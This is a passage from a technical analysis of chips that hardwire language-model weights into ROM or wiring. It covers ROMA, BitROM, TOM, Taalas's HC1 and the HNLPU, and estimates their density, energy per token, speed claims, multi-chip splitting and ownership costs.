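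TOM replaces the grid with ordinary logic. Guan and colleagues use design software to treat each block of weights as a function that takes an address and outputs bits, and to build the smallest circuit that computes it. An output of 0 needs no circuit, and weights with common patterns can share parts. In one small example, this cuts the number of transistors from 64 to 28. The method works well on BitNet-2B, in which about 40% of the weights are 0. Each weight takes two bits, and the codes for +1 and −1 each contain a single 1, so about 70% of all the bits are 0.

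The resulting density is 15 megabytes per square millimetre at 7 nanometres, 3.5 times that of a standard ROM. The chip would generate 3,306 tokens a second using 5.33 watts, but its context would be limited to 1,024 tokens. Guan and colleagues also laid out the ROM blocks in detail, and the area and power were within 5% of the first estimate. That check makes TOM's density somewhat more credible than ROMA's, but the density applies only to models with many zero weights.

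### What can still change

All three designs include rewritable adapters. In BitROM's tests, an adapter that added 0.22% more weights raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on a set of reading questions from 32.5 to 40.8. This shows that an adapter can fit a fixed model to a task, which is much less than improving the model overall. Guan and colleagues say an adapter could also compensate for errors in the model or defects in the chip.

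Wang and colleagues argue that fixing the rest is acceptable because base models have already used nearly all available training data and now improve slowly, so an update every few years would be enough. The argument may hold for small models on phones. It is much weaker for a superhuman model, which would presumably appear while models were still improving quickly. Kimi K3 came only about a year after K2.

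The table compares the options. A megabyte is 8 megabits (Mb), and the ROM densities leave out the rest of the chip.

| Where the weights are | Process | Density, Mb per mm² | Energy per bit, picojoules | What can change after manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 or LPDDR5 | separate chips | takes no processor area | 29 or 7 | everything |
| HBM4 (Jalapeño uses HBM4) | separate stacks | 67 for a stacked research design | 3 | everything |
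| SRAM (Groq, Cerebras) | 7 nm | 22 | well below DRAM; rises with distance | any model that fits |
| SRAM and HBM with transformer circuits (Etched) | 4 nm | as for SRAM and HBM | as for SRAM and HBM | any model the circuits support |
| Standard mask ROM | 7 nm | 34 | similar to ROMA | adapter and cache |
| ROMA | 7 nm | 50 | 0.09, with arithmetic | adapter and cache |
| BitROM | 65 nm | 5 | 0.06, with arithmetic | adapter and cache |
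| Weights as logic circuits (TOM) | 7 nm | 120 | 0.4 for the whole chip, perhaps 0.06 for the ROM | adapter and cache |

Taalas's HC1 belongs near the bottom of this range, as do designs that put the weights in the metal wiring. ROMA's density is based on the ROM area of about 300 square millimetres that Guan and colleagues give. The energy figures for ROM are less exact than those for DRAM because each is a design's total energy divided by the number of bits it reads. The lower figure for TOM is based on the power the ROM still uses after the chip switches off its unused parts.

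### The energy of one token

At 4 bits per weight, a chip running Llama 3.1 8B has to read 32 billion bits for each token. Fetching them takes about 98 millijoules from HBM4, 235 from LPDDR5 and 940 from DDR5.

The best estimate of ROM's energy use comes from ROMA, which uses 33.1 watts to generate 24,100 tokens a second, or 1.4 millijoules per token. That is with 2-bit weights, so 4-bit weights should take about 2.8 millijoules. The smaller Llama takes 1.04 millijoules at 4 bits, which also scales to 2.8 at 8 billion weights. This includes the energy for arithmetic. If arithmetic took the same energy on a chip with DRAM, each token would take about 36 times as much energy with HBM4 as with ROM, 85 times as much with LPDDR5 and nearly 340 times as much with DDR5.

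The other two designs show how uncertain the ROM figure is. At BitROM's efficiency, 8 billion weights would take 0.8 millijoules per token at the low voltage and 3.1 at the high one. TOM uses 1.6 millijoules for only 2 billion weights, which scales to 6.4 for 8 billion. HBM4, at the same 2 bits per weight, would use only about eight times as much as TOM. Fixed weights still use clearly less energy, but no particular ratio is reliable until someone has measured a chip.

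Real computers also spend energy on more than fetching weights. Wang and colleagues ran the smaller Llama on an RTX 4090, a high-end desktop GPU, and got 219 tokens a second. At its rated 450 watts, the GPU would use about 2 joules per token, over a thousand times ROMA's figure. That ratio overstates ROMA's advantage, because it compares a simulation with a real machine at its maximum power.

### Batching closes most of the gap

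Batching divides the energy of each fetch among the streams:

energy per token ≈ energy to fetch the weights ÷ number of streams + energy for the arithmetic

With HBM4 and the same 2.8 millijoules of arithmetic, a token takes about 101 millijoules for one stream, 15 for 8 streams, 5.9 for 32 and 3.6 for 128. ROM's energy advantage therefore drops from 36 times to 5.4, 2.1 and 1.3 times. These figures leave out the KV cache, which a chip with fixed weights also has to read.

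OpenAI's benchmarks show a similar effect on real hardware. Nvidia's GB200 handled up to 44,960 tokens a second per kilowatt when running gpt-oss-120b, counting both prompts and replies. When set up to serve one stream as fast as possible, it handled only 427 tokens a second per kilowatt, about 105 times fewer. Fetching weights explains only part of the difference, because that setup also leaves much of the hardware waiting. Jalapeño handled 22,935 at the same speed per user, presumably because it can serve many users at once at that speed, which doesn't help someone running only one copy.

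So fixed weights save the most energy in a machine that runs a single copy, such as one on a desk. In a busy data centre, they would save much less, and the operator would still lose the freedom to change models.

### What a desktop can supply and cool

People already run the 450-watt RTX 4090 in desktops, so it is a reasonable reference point for power. The next table shows the power needed to read the weights for one copy of a model at 100 tokens a second, with 4 bits per weight. The ROM column is scaled up from ROMA's energy use and also includes the power for arithmetic. The last row is a hypothetical model that uses a trillion weights for every token.

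| Model | Active weights | DDR5 | LPDDR5 | HBM4 | ROM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 94 W | 24 W | 10 W | 0.3 W |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 384 W | 96 W | 40 W | 1.1 W |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 1,220 W | 306 W | 127 W | 3.6 W |
| Conventional model | 1 trillion | 11,800 W | 2,940 W | 1,220 W | 35 W |

Power alone rarely forces a designer to fix the weights in ROM. With HBM4, 450 watts would be enough to read about 370 billion active weights per token, several times as many as Kimi K3 uses. The same power would read about 150 billion from LPDDR5 and about 38 billion from DDR5. Memory bandwidth and capacity usually become limits before power does. To read Kimi K2's weights fast enough, a machine would need 32 of the LPDDR5 modules that Ma and Patterson list. One stack of HBM4 has enough bandwidth but less than a tenth of the capacity needed. The exception is a very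 large conventional model, which would stay within the power limit only if its weights were in ROM.

The ROM column leaves out the power that idle circuits draw, which could be the larger problem. TOM uses only 5.33 watts because it cuts the power to every layer that isn't in use. Guan and colleagues calculate that it would otherwise use 25.8 watts, of which the ROM would draw 21.3. At the same power per weight, ROM holding the 116.8 billion weights of gpt-oss-120b would draw about 1,200 watts, far more than a desktop could cool.

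A model always runs its layers in the same order, so the chip can leave idle layers off and switch on the next one while the current one is working. With two of its 36 layers on at a time, gpt-oss-120b would need about 70 watts for its ROM. Switching on only the selected experts would save more, but they are selected just before they are used, so their circuits would have to switch on almost instantly. Guan and colleagues expect their circuits to be fast enough, though they have simulated this only for a model of 2 billion weights.

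## Check the method against a chip that exists

ROMA, BitROM and TOM exist only in simulation, but Taalas has manufactured the HC1 and lets the public use it through a chatbot. Taalas' *Products* calls it a technology demonstrator and lists TSMC's 6-nanometre process, 53 billion transistors and an area of 815 square millimetres, which is close to the largest a factory can print as one chip. Bajic says a team of 24 developed it for about $30 million, which heise online considers very little for such a chip.

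### How the HC1 holds a model

Mask ROM stores the weights, and SRAM on the same chip stores the KV cache and any adapters. Bajic says in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) that a single transistor stores four bits of a weight and also does the multiplication. Taalas keeps the method secret, saying only that it is fully digital.

One known trick would fit that description. A model multiplies each input number by thousands of weights, but a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so the chip could calculate the 16 possible products once and put them on 16 lines. Each weight would then need only one transistor, connected to the line that carries the right product. ROMA saves transistors in a similar way. Taalas has not confirmed that the HC1 uses this trick.

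At one transistor per weight, the weights take up only 8 billion of the chip's 53 billion transistors. The other 45 billion must make up everything else, including the SRAM, the control circuits and the adders that sum the products.

A chip has its transistors at the bottom and layers of metal wiring above them. In Taalas's design, a new model changes only two metal layers out of more than 100 layers, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). The factory can reuse the masks for all the others. Tom's Hardware Italia's *Un nuovo chip demolisce le prestazioni di Nvidia H200* describes software that turns a model's weights into a chip design in about a week. Taalas says it takes two months to go from receiving the weights to having working cards. That figure still needs validation in production, according to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to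 Advance AI Workload Optimization*. The best test would be a second model on the same base, but so far the public has seen only Llama 3.1 8B.

### Speed

Taalas measured 16,960 tokens a second for one user on its HC1 chip, with prompts and replies of about 1,000 tokens each. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* lists that figure alongside 594 for Nvidia's B200. For the same model, heise online lists about 230 tokens a second for Nvidia's H200, 609 for Groq, 916 for SambaNova and 1,936 for Cerebras. The HC1 is therefore nearly nine times as fast as Cerebras, a ratio Bajic rounds up to "nearly 10X".

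Outside trials came fairly close to the company's figure. heise online reached almost 16,000 tokens a second with the chatbot. Tom's Hardware Italia reports nearly 20,000 on simple questions and 15,000 to 16,000 on harder ones. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* gives a range of 14,357 to 16,960 tokens a second without naming who measured it. It also mentions a month-by-month history of the Second World War that took 0.138 seconds.

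These trials are weaker evidence than they look. The chip takes about 60 milliseconds to generate a 1,000-token reply, and many internet connections take at least that long to deliver it, so anyone timing the chatbot from outside would have to rely largely on the service's own speed figure. The trials are still strong evidence that the chip is extremely fast, but they don't test its power use.

The traffic formula shows why no ordinary processor comes close to the HC1's speed. The HC1's weights take 3 or 6 bits each, so all 8 billion fill between 3 and 6 gigabytes. A processor that fetched them from memory 17,000 times a second would need 51 to 102 terabytes a second of bandwidth, and OpenAI's Jalapeño has 15.4.

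SiliconANGLE repeats Taalas's claim that the HC1 is 73 times as fast as an H200. By the same formula, an H100, the H200's predecessor, has enough bandwidth to read 4 gigabytes of weights about 840 times a second, so the H200's 230 tokens a second is far below what its memory would allow. The HC1 is still about 20 times as fast as the H100's theoretical limit, which the GPU could reach only with perfect software.

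A personal computer would waste most of this speed. One copy needs perhaps 100 tokens a second, and the HC1 produces 170 times as many. A slower chip could share each adder among more weights, which might leave room for a larger model. Nobody seems to have published such a design for the HC1's technology, so the possible gain is unknown.

### Power and energy per token

Bajic told The Next Platform that an HC1 card draws about 200 watts, and that a server with ten cards and two ordinary processors draws 2,500 watts. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* and Tom's Hardware Italia both give 250 watts per card, which is also the server's total divided by ten. The 200-watt and 250-watt figures are compatible if the ten cards draw 2,000 watts and the rest of the server draws 500.

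energy per token = power ÷ tokens per second

At 17,000 tokens a second, the card alone uses about 12 millijoules per token, or about 15 including its share of the server's energy. At the slowest reported speed, 14,357 tokens a second, it uses about 14 millijoules alone and 17 with the server's share.

ROMA estimated 2.8 millijoules for a model of this size with 4-bit weights, and TOM estimated 6.4 with 2-bit weights. The real chip uses four to five times the first estimate and about twice the second. Some of the gap is expected, because the simulations cover only the chip, while a card also loses power in its voltage converters. Even so, the earlier power figures for ROM look too low by a factor of four or five. With that correction, the hypothetical model that uses a trillion weights for every token would need about 150 to 185 watts at 100 tokens a second instead of 35, which a desktop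 could still cool.

The energy advantage over separate memory chips also shrinks, from 36-fold for the simulated ROM to seven- to ninefold for the HC1. Fetching the same model from HBM4 and doing the arithmetic took about 101 millijoules per token for a single stream. That figure leaves out the rest of the processor, so the comparison probably understates the HC1's advantage a little.

The calculation assumes that a card produces 17,000 tokens a second in total, but Taalas gives that speed per user. Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers work one after another, so a chip serving one user leaves most of its weight circuits waiting at any moment. If the HC1 can use the waiting layers to serve other users, it uses less energy per token than calculated here. It is also unknown how much power the chip draws when idle. At 100 tokens a second, 12 millijoules per token comes to only 1.2 watts, but a chip with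 53 billion transistors would leak far more than that unless it could switch most of them off. At desktop speeds, the HC1 could therefore draw anywhere from a few watts to a large part of the card's 200 watts.

Taalas's claim of ten times less power probably refers to whole racks. Financial Express reports 12 to 15 kilowatts for a rack of HC1 servers and 120 to 600 kilowatts for a rack of GPUs. The difference between single chips is smaller, since Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, only 3.5 times as much as an HC1 card. For a single user, the difference in energy per token is much larger than tenfold. An H200 that drew its full 700 watts to produce 230 tokens a second would use about 3 joules per token, about 250 times as much as the HC1. Batching requests from many users would close much of that gap.

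Outsiders can't check the third claim, that the HC1 costs 20 times less to build. In February, heise online noted that Taalas had not announced a price. The Kaitchup puts the cost at 0.75 cents per million tokens, or about 46 cents an hour per card at full speed. Electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour would make up less than 4 cents of that.

### Lost quality and a short context

Taalas chose the HC1's mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights before the industry had settled on standard formats for low-bit weights. Three bits per weight is about as few as an ordinary model can tolerate. The mix doesn't quite match Bajic's remark about four bits per transistor, and Taalas has not explained the difference.

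The Kaitchup's author, who worked for Taalas as a contractor on quantisation and evaluation, writes that the format "clearly impacts model quality" but calls better quantisation the easy part of the next version. Given the author's interest in the company, the admission is more convincing than the forecast. heise online says it is unclear how well the HC1 would handle tasks harder than chat. The speed comparisons are between a lower-quality Llama on the HC1 and a better one on most of the other hardware, and there are no benchmark scores for the hardwired model to show how much worse it is.

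Taalas says the context length is configurable, but its product page doesn't list a maximum or the amount of SRAM. The transistor count sets an upper limit. If all 45 billion transistors that don't hold weights were SRAM, with six to a cell, they would store about 940 megabytes. At 131 kilobytes of cache per token, the context could not exceed about 7,000 tokens, or 14,000 if the cache used 8 bits per number instead of 16. The true maximum must be well below these figures, because the chip also needs adders and control circuits, and adapters take up some of the same SRAM.

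The 2,000 or so tokens in Taalas's speed test need 268 megabytes of memory at 16 bits. That takes about 13 billion transistors, or a quarter of the chip's total, which is plausible. The model's full context of 131,072 tokens would need more than 800 billion transistors.

A version for personal computers could keep the cache in ordinary DRAM instead. With memory that delivers 100 gigabytes a second, it could generate about 370 tokens a second at 2,000 tokens of context, but only 6 at full context, as calculated earlier.

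### Ten million parameters per square millimetre

The HC1 fits 8 billion parameters into 815 square millimetres, or 9.8 million per square millimetre. This density is the most useful number from the HC1 because the area includes everything the chip needs to run the model: SRAM, adders and control circuits as well as ROM.

The existing chip stores between 29 and 59 megabits per square millimetre, depending on how many weights take 6 bits. The simulated ROMA chip holds 8 billion 2-bit weights in 504 square millimetres, or about 32 megabits per square millimetre averaged over the whole chip. The two chips' manufacturing processes are closely related, so the simulated density looks realistic, although the simulated energy does not.

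At the HC1's density, larger models need a lot of silicon. The last column of the table uses Taalas's target of 20 billion parameters per chip for its next generation.

| Model | Total parameters | Silicon at the HC1's density | Chips like the HC1 | Chips with 20 billion each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 815 mm² | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 11,900 mm² | 15 | 6 |
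| Kimi K2 | 1,040 billion | 106,000 mm² | 130 | 52 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 285,000 mm² | 350 | 140 |

Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that even models with trillions of parameters would take only a few tens of chips. At 20 billion parameters per chip, a model with about one trillion parameters would take about 50 chips, which fits his estimate, but a model the size of Kimi K3 would need well over a hundred.

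The table gives only a rough estimate for any particular model. A model that keeps long texts in SRAM would need more area, and one with fewer bits per weight might need less. Taalas has simulated DeepSeek R1 on a set of its chips but has not shown the hardware. Today, a machine with one hardwired chip like the HC1 can run a model of at most about 8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Kimi K2.

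### The next chip and the sale to AMD

After the first HC1, Taalas planned to have a medium-sized reasoning model on the same platform in its laboratory in spring 2026. It planned to follow in winter with a frontier model spread over several chips on a second platform, HC2. HC2 would use standard 4-bit floating-point weights, which should recover some of the lost quality.

If HC2 chips are as large as the HC1, 20 billion parameters per chip means about 25 million per square millimetre, or 98 megabits at 4 bits each. That is two and a half times the HC1's parameter density and about twice the density of ROMA's memory alone. Taalas has enough spare transistors for this, since weights use only 8 billion of the HC1's 53 billion, but the higher density is still a target, and the HC1 achieved 10 million parameters per square millimetre.

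HC2 does not seem to have shipped. When AMD announced on 6 August 2026 that it was buying Taalas, the existing chip was still the one with the small Llama, according to the German report *AMD macht ernst*. Another German report, *AMD-Aktie*, says AMD completed the purchase on 17 November and gave no schedule for the first products.

AMD's announcements also leave out the price. Press reports put it at up to $2.9 billion, and *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* says $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions. That would leave about $1.5 billion guaranteed, for a company that had raised $219 million from investors.

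AMD plans to build Taalas's technology into its AI accelerators and combine it with its Instinct GPUs in data-centre systems. Futurum doubts that the HC1 line will continue in its current form. It expects AMD to use Taalas's team and fast design process to adapt chips to large customers' workloads, perhaps by hardwiring only part of a GPU. Taalas was already aiming at data centres before the sale. It has come closer than any other company to a single-model chip for a desktop, but it has announced no plan to make one.

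## Split a model that is too large for one chip

The HC1 has an area of 815 square millimetres, close to that of the largest single chip a factory can print. A printing machine projects the image of a mask, also called a reticle, onto a small field of the silicon wafer, then moves to the next field and repeats the exposure. The largest field that one exposure can cover is called the reticle limit, and it is 858 square millimetres according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The limit is more likely to fall than to rise, since The Next Platform notes that the next generation of machines, called High-NA, will halve it.

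Cerebras gets around the limit by leaving the wafer uncut, making a single chip of 46,225 square millimetres. This works because every field carries the same pattern, so one set of masks prints the whole wafer. A hardwired chip's fields need different patterns because they hold different weights, so leaving the wafer uncut wouldn't save any masks. Designers therefore normally divide a larger hardwired model among several chips.

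### By layers or within layers

The simpler division is a pipeline. One chip holds the first few layers, the next chip holds the layers after that, and so on. Each chip only has to pass the next one the list of numbers that represents the current token. In gpt-oss-120b this list has 2,880 numbers, or 5.8 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Each chip keeps the KV cache for its own layers, so the cache never moves between chips.

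Sending data between chips adds very little delay. A link that carries 128 gigabytes a second sends 5.8 kilobytes in 45 nanoseconds, and the link itself might add as much as 100 nanoseconds more. Sixteen chips require 15 crossings, which add about 2 microseconds to the 10,000 that each token takes at 100 tokens a second. Even if a cheap link took 10 microseconds per crossing, a pipeline of 50 chips would lose only about 5% of its speed. The Next Platform reports that ordinary PCI-Express, the standard connection for cards inside a computer, is fast enough to link HC1 cards.

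A pipeline doesn't speed up a single stream, because only one chip works on it at a time. If a machine with 50 chips runs one copy, 49 of them are idle at any moment. A data centre fills the idle time with other users' streams. The owner of a desktop machine can't, but hardwired chips are so fast that a single stream would still run faster than needed.

The alternative is to give every chip a slice of every layer, so that all the chips work on the same token at the same time. This helps ordinary processors a lot because each one reads its share of the weights from its own memory in parallel. A hardwired chip has no weights to fetch, so it gains less. It also has to exchange partial results with the other chips several times in every layer, while a pipeline needs only one transfer per chip.

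With a large mixture-of-experts model, a designer may have to split single layers across chips. Kimi K2's trillion weights are spread over 61 layers, or about 17 billion per layer, which is twice what the HC1 holds. Kimi K3 has about 30 billion per layer, too many even for a chip that holds 20 billion. A layer is convenient to split by expert because each expert does its calculation independently. The chips that share a layer only have to receive the token's numbers and then add up the experts' results.

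### Weights in the wiring

The most detailed published plan for a hardwired model on many chips is *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, a 2025 paper by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions. Its design, the HNLPU, divides gpt-oss-120b among sixteen 5-nanometre chips with a total area of 13,232 square millimetres.

The paper first describes the obvious way to hardwire a model, which is to build a small multiplier for every weight. A multiplier for one fixed 4-bit weight needs 42.5 transistors on average, about a sixth as many as one that accepts any weight. Including its share of the adders, each weight still needs over 200 transistors. Hardwiring all of gpt-oss-120b this way would take about 176,000 square millimetres of chip, and so more than 200 sets of masks.

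The HNLPU needs far fewer multipliers because a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. Each output of a layer is a sum of 2,880 inputs, each multiplied by a weight, so on average about 180 inputs share each value. The chip adds up the inputs that share a weight and multiplies the total once, because ax + ay = a(x + y). The circuit that calculates one output, which the paper calls a hardwired neuron, has a region for each of the 16 values. A metal wire leads each input to the region for its weight, so the weight is stored only in where the wire ends.

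A neuron with six inputs and only two possible weights, 2 and 5, shows the steps:

| Input | Value | In binary | Weight | Wire leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 11 | 2 | region 2 |
| B | 1 | 01 | 5 | region 5 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 2 | region 2 |
| D | 3 | 11 | 5 | region 5 |
| E | 3 | 11 | 5 | region 5 |
| F | 1 | 01 | 2 | region 2 |

The direct method takes six multiplications, and the products add up to 6 + 5 + 4 + 15 + 15 + 2 = 47. Adding by region first takes only two multiplications. A, C and F add up to 6, and B, D and E add up to 7, so the total is 2 × 6 + 5 × 7 = 47.

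The HNLPU simplifies the additions as well by sending each input one binary digit at a time, starting with the lowest. A region then only has to count how many of its wires carry a 1:

1. The lowest digits in region 2 are 1, 0 and 1, so the count is 2. In region 5 they are 1, 1 and 1, so the count is 3. The neuron calculates 2 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 19.
2. The next digits in region 2 are 1, 1 and 0, which makes 2. In region 5 they are 0, 1 and 1, which also makes 2. The neuron calculates 2 × 2 + 5 × 2 = 14, and doubles it to 28 because these digits are worth twice as much.
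3. The total is 19 + 28 = 47.

To change the weight of A from 2 to 5, the designer moves the end of one wire from region 2 to region 5, without changing any transistors. Region 2 then adds up to 3 and region 5 to 10, so the result is 2 × 3 + 5 × 10 = 56.

The real design replaces 2,880 multipliers and a very large adder with 16 multipliers and a small adder, but an input of 8 binary digits takes eight steps instead of one. The HC1 may use a similar trick in the opposite order. It would multiply first and then use each weight to select a product, while the HNLPU uses each weight to select a group and multiplies last.

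Since the transistors no longer depend on the weights, they can be the same on all 16 chips. The number of inputs each region will receive isn't known in advance, so each neuron has 106 small counters with 32 inputs each, and the wiring assigns them to regions as needed. Ninety full counters would handle 2,880 inputs, and the other 16 allow for one partly filled counter per region. The wires that hold the weights run in four of the upper metal layers, so the chips can share most of their masks. This cuts the one-time cost from billions of dollars to an estimated $184 million.

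To measure how much area wiring saves, the team laid out a block of 1,024 by 128 weights in both ways. The wired version took a fifteenth of the area of the version with one multiplier per weight. It was only 5% smaller than an SRAM holding the same weights, but it also does the arithmetic, for which the SRAM needs other circuits.

### Sixteen chips

The chips form a grid of four rows and four columns, and each has a direct link to every other chip in its row and column. The design splits every layer across all 16 chips, so each chip holds 8 of the layer's 128 experts and a slice of its attention weights. Each chip also has a full copy of the small part that selects experts. These copies take up almost no area and avoid an exchange of data between chips.

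For each token, the steps in a layer are as follows:

1. Each chip multiplies a quarter of the token's 2,880 numbers by its slice of the attention weights. The four chips in a column add up their results.
2. The chips in a column share the KV cache, with every fourth token on the same chip. Each chip compares the new token with its quarter of the text, and the column combines the results.
3. Each chip applies its slice of the attention layer's output weights. Exchanges along the rows and columns give every chip the full list of 2,880 numbers.
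4. Every chip works out which four experts the token needs. The chips that hold those experts run them without communicating.
5. All 16 chips add up the experts' results.

This takes about seven sequential exchanges per layer, or about 250 for all 36 layers. At 100 nanoseconds each, they add about 25 microseconds per token, which is more than ten times the delay of a simple pipeline but still very little. The communication circuits take up about 5% of each chip's area and use 16% of its power.

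Each chip also has 320 megabytes of SRAM for the cache, and HBM for whatever doesn't fit. The 16 chips together have 5.1 gigabytes of SRAM, slightly more than the 4.8 gigabytes of cache that one copy of gpt-oss-120b needs at its full context, so a version for a single user could do without most of the HBM. But a busy server would need it, because 216 streams of 2,000 tokens each would take up about 17 gigabytes in total.

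The HNLPU fits 8.8 million parameters into each square millimetre, close to the HC1's 9.8 million. Since two teams reached similar densities with different methods, roughly 10 million parameters per square millimetre is a fairly solid estimate for current designs, although the HNLPU needs a newer manufacturing process to reach its density and reserves more room for the cache.

### What the simulation found

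The system would generate 249,960 tokens a second and draw 6.9 kilowatts, or about 28 millijoules per token. These figures come from layout and simulation, and nobody has made a chip. The team wrote the circuits in a hardware description language, used standard design software to place and wire them, and checked that the layout met the factory's rules and could run at 1 gigahertz. It estimated power from the simulated activity of the circuits, and used two other simulators to estimate the delays between chips and the speed of each chip.

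This check is fairly thorough for a paper design, but it leaves out manufacturing problems. The paper lists spare circuits and error correction as future work, so the current design has no provision for defects in its 827-square-millimetre chips. Adapters are also future work, so this version could not be adjusted after it left the factory.

Like a pipeline of chips, the HNLPU works on many tokens at once. Each of its 36 layers has six stages, so up to 216 tokens can be in progress, and one finishes every 4 microseconds. A token takes 864 microseconds to pass through every stage, so a single stream generates only 1,157 tokens a second. The tokens of a prompt don't have to wait for each other, so a single user's prompt could fill all 216 places. At the full rate, the system would read 100,000 tokens in 0.4 seconds. Long prompts would be somewhat slower, since the published rate is for texts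 of about 2,000 tokens.

### Is it 5,555 times as fast as an H100?

This claim relies on a weak baseline, the 45 tokens a second that the team measured on one H100. The paper says the team tuned each system for its best throughput, but it compares a design serving 216 streams with a GPU that was apparently serving one. Per stream, the HNLPU is 26 times as fast as the measured H100, but less than twice as fast as the H100's theoretical limit of 670 tokens a second.

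SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* measures the same model with batching and reports 8,973 tokens a second per GPU when each user gets 50 tokens a second. The tests ran between March and May 2026, on newer software than the paper's. Dividing 249,960 by 8,973 gives a ratio of about 28.

That figure depends on SemiAnalysis counting prompts as well as replies. Each request in its test has 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of reply, so only about 997 of the 8,973 tokens are newly generated. Counting only those raises the ratio to about 250. The lower ratio is fairer for this kind of work, since a prompt token takes up a place in the HNLPU's stages just as a generated one does. For work that consists mostly of generating text, the ratio would lie between the two, because an H100 with fewer prompt tokens to process would have more time to generate new ones.

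The advantage also depends on how fast each user's text has to appear. At 200 tokens a second per user, the H100's total falls to 2,558 tokens a second and the ratio rises to 98. No setting in the SemiAnalysis table comes near the HNLPU's speed of 1,157 tokens a second per user.

The HNLPU also has 16 times as much silicon as an H100, so a ratio of 28 means less than twice the output per square millimetre. The paper claims 1,047 times as many tokens per joule, but the ratio is about 5 using SemiAnalysis's total and the paper's own figure of 1.3 kilowatts per H100, or about 47 if only generated text is counted.

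Newer GPUs narrow the gap further. A separate SemiAnalysis comparison lists Nvidia's GB200 at 42,816 tokens a second per chip when each user receives 113 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* gives 38,497 per chip for AMD's GPU when each user receives 50. About six of either chip would match the 16-chip system's total tokens per second.

The paper's comparison with Cerebras has a similar weakness. It claims the HNLPU has 85 times the throughput of Cerebras, based on 2,940 tokens a second measured through Cerebras's public service. That looks like the speed of a single request. If so, one user would get a faster reply from Cerebras than from the HNLPU.

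### The ownership costs

The paper also uses the figure of 45 tokens a second to estimate costs over three years. It compares a rack of eight HNLPUs, at $186 million, with a cluster of 10,000 H100s, at $530 million. At 45 tokens a second per GPU, the rack would produce 4.4 times as many tokens as the cluster, and 12.65 times as many per dollar. If the operator replaced the model every year, the rack would cost $275 million and produce 8.57 times as many tokens per dollar as the cluster.

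With the batched figures, the result reverses. The table keeps all the paper's costs and changes only the speed of the H100.

| Speed of one H100, tokens a second | One HNLPU equals | Rack's tokens per dollar relative to the cluster, same model for three years | The same, with a new model every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, as in the paper | 5,555 H100s | 12.65 | 8.57 |
| 997, replies only | 251 H100s | 0.57 | 0.39 |
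| 8,973, prompts and replies | 28 H100s | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The cluster produces 8,973 tokens a second, about 45 times as many as the rack, and gives 16 times as many tokens per dollar. If only replies count, the cluster is still ahead by a factor of 1.75, or 2.6 with yearly updates.

This doesn't show that the HNLPU is a bad design. Nearly all of the rack's $186 million is the cost of creating the chips, spread over only eight systems. The paper assumes that one system would be enough for a high-volume service, and adds that building more would spread the cost further. By its figures, an H100 costs about $53,000 over three years, so a system that replaces 28 of them is worth about $1.5 million. Recovering the $184 million cost of creating the chips would take more than 120 such systems, and more once the costs of running them and making further chips are included. If each system replaced 251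 GPUs, about 14 systems would be enough before those extra costs.

The HNLPU uses 16 chips near the reticle limit for a model with 117 billion parameters. That amount of silicon is what matters for a personal computer, and the comparison with 10,000 GPUs matters little.

### DeepSeek R1 and a trillion parameters

Taalas has simulated a larger model, DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The Kaitchup reports results of about 12,000 tokens a second per user and 7.6 cents per million tokens. Wccftech reports the same speed on 30 chips, but describes it as something Taalas has already achieved. The Next Platform guesses that the model would need about 35 cards.

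To fit R1 on thirty chips, each chip would have to hold 22 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the HC1 holds. At the HC1's density, R1 would need 84 chips. The simulation therefore seems to describe Taalas's planned next generation of chips rather than the existing HC1.

Running R1 at 12,000 tokens a second also assumes faster circuits than the HC1's. The HC1 takes about 59 microseconds per token for 32 layers, or about 1.8 microseconds per layer. R1 has 61 layers, so each could take only about 1.4 microseconds, including the time to pass data between chips. That is plausible for a newer design, but it would need fast links between chips. A personal machine running at 100 tokens a second would have over a hundred times as long for each token.

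The price of 7.6 cents per million tokens seems to depend on users sharing the cards. At the HC1's 46 cents an hour per card, thirty cards serving one user at 12,000 tokens a second would cost about 32 cents per million tokens. To get down to 7.6 cents, the new cards would have to be much cheaper, or about four users would have to share the pipeline.

In an article that Autobound (2026) reproduces, The Register estimates that a model with a trillion parameters would need 50 chips, each holding 20 billion parameters. The article says Nvidia's LPX systems would need a few dozen GPUs and at least 2,000 Groq chips for a model of that size. The 50-chip estimate is a simple division that doesn't allow for long contexts or for layers that don't fit neatly onto whole chips.

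The Register also expects AMD to use GPUs to read prompts and Taalas's chips to generate replies. The GPUs would then need a second copy of the weights in ordinary memory. A data centre can share that copy among many users, but a single-user machine would again need most of the memory that hardwiring was supposed to replace. It would do better to read prompts on the hardwired chips too.

Fifty chips the size of the HC1 have about 41,000 square millimetres of silicon, almost as much as Cerebras's whole wafer. If each drew 200 watts, as the HC1 card does, they would draw 10 kilowatts when all were busy. While the machine generates text for one user, only one chip has to work at a time, so the machine could stay within a desktop's power limits if the idle chips used almost nothing. Processing a long prompt at full speed would keep all 50 busy, so the machine would have to process it more slowly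 to avoid overheating.

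## Price the chip and the one-time costs

A factory sells silicon by the wafer, a round slice 300 millimetres across on which it prints many copies of a chip. The cost of one chip depends on the price of the wafer, how many chips fit on it and how many of them work:

chips per wafer ≈ π × diameter² ÷ (4 × chip area) − π × diameter ÷ √(2 × chip area)

yield (share that work) ≈ exp(−defect density × chip area)

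cost per working chip = wafer price ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

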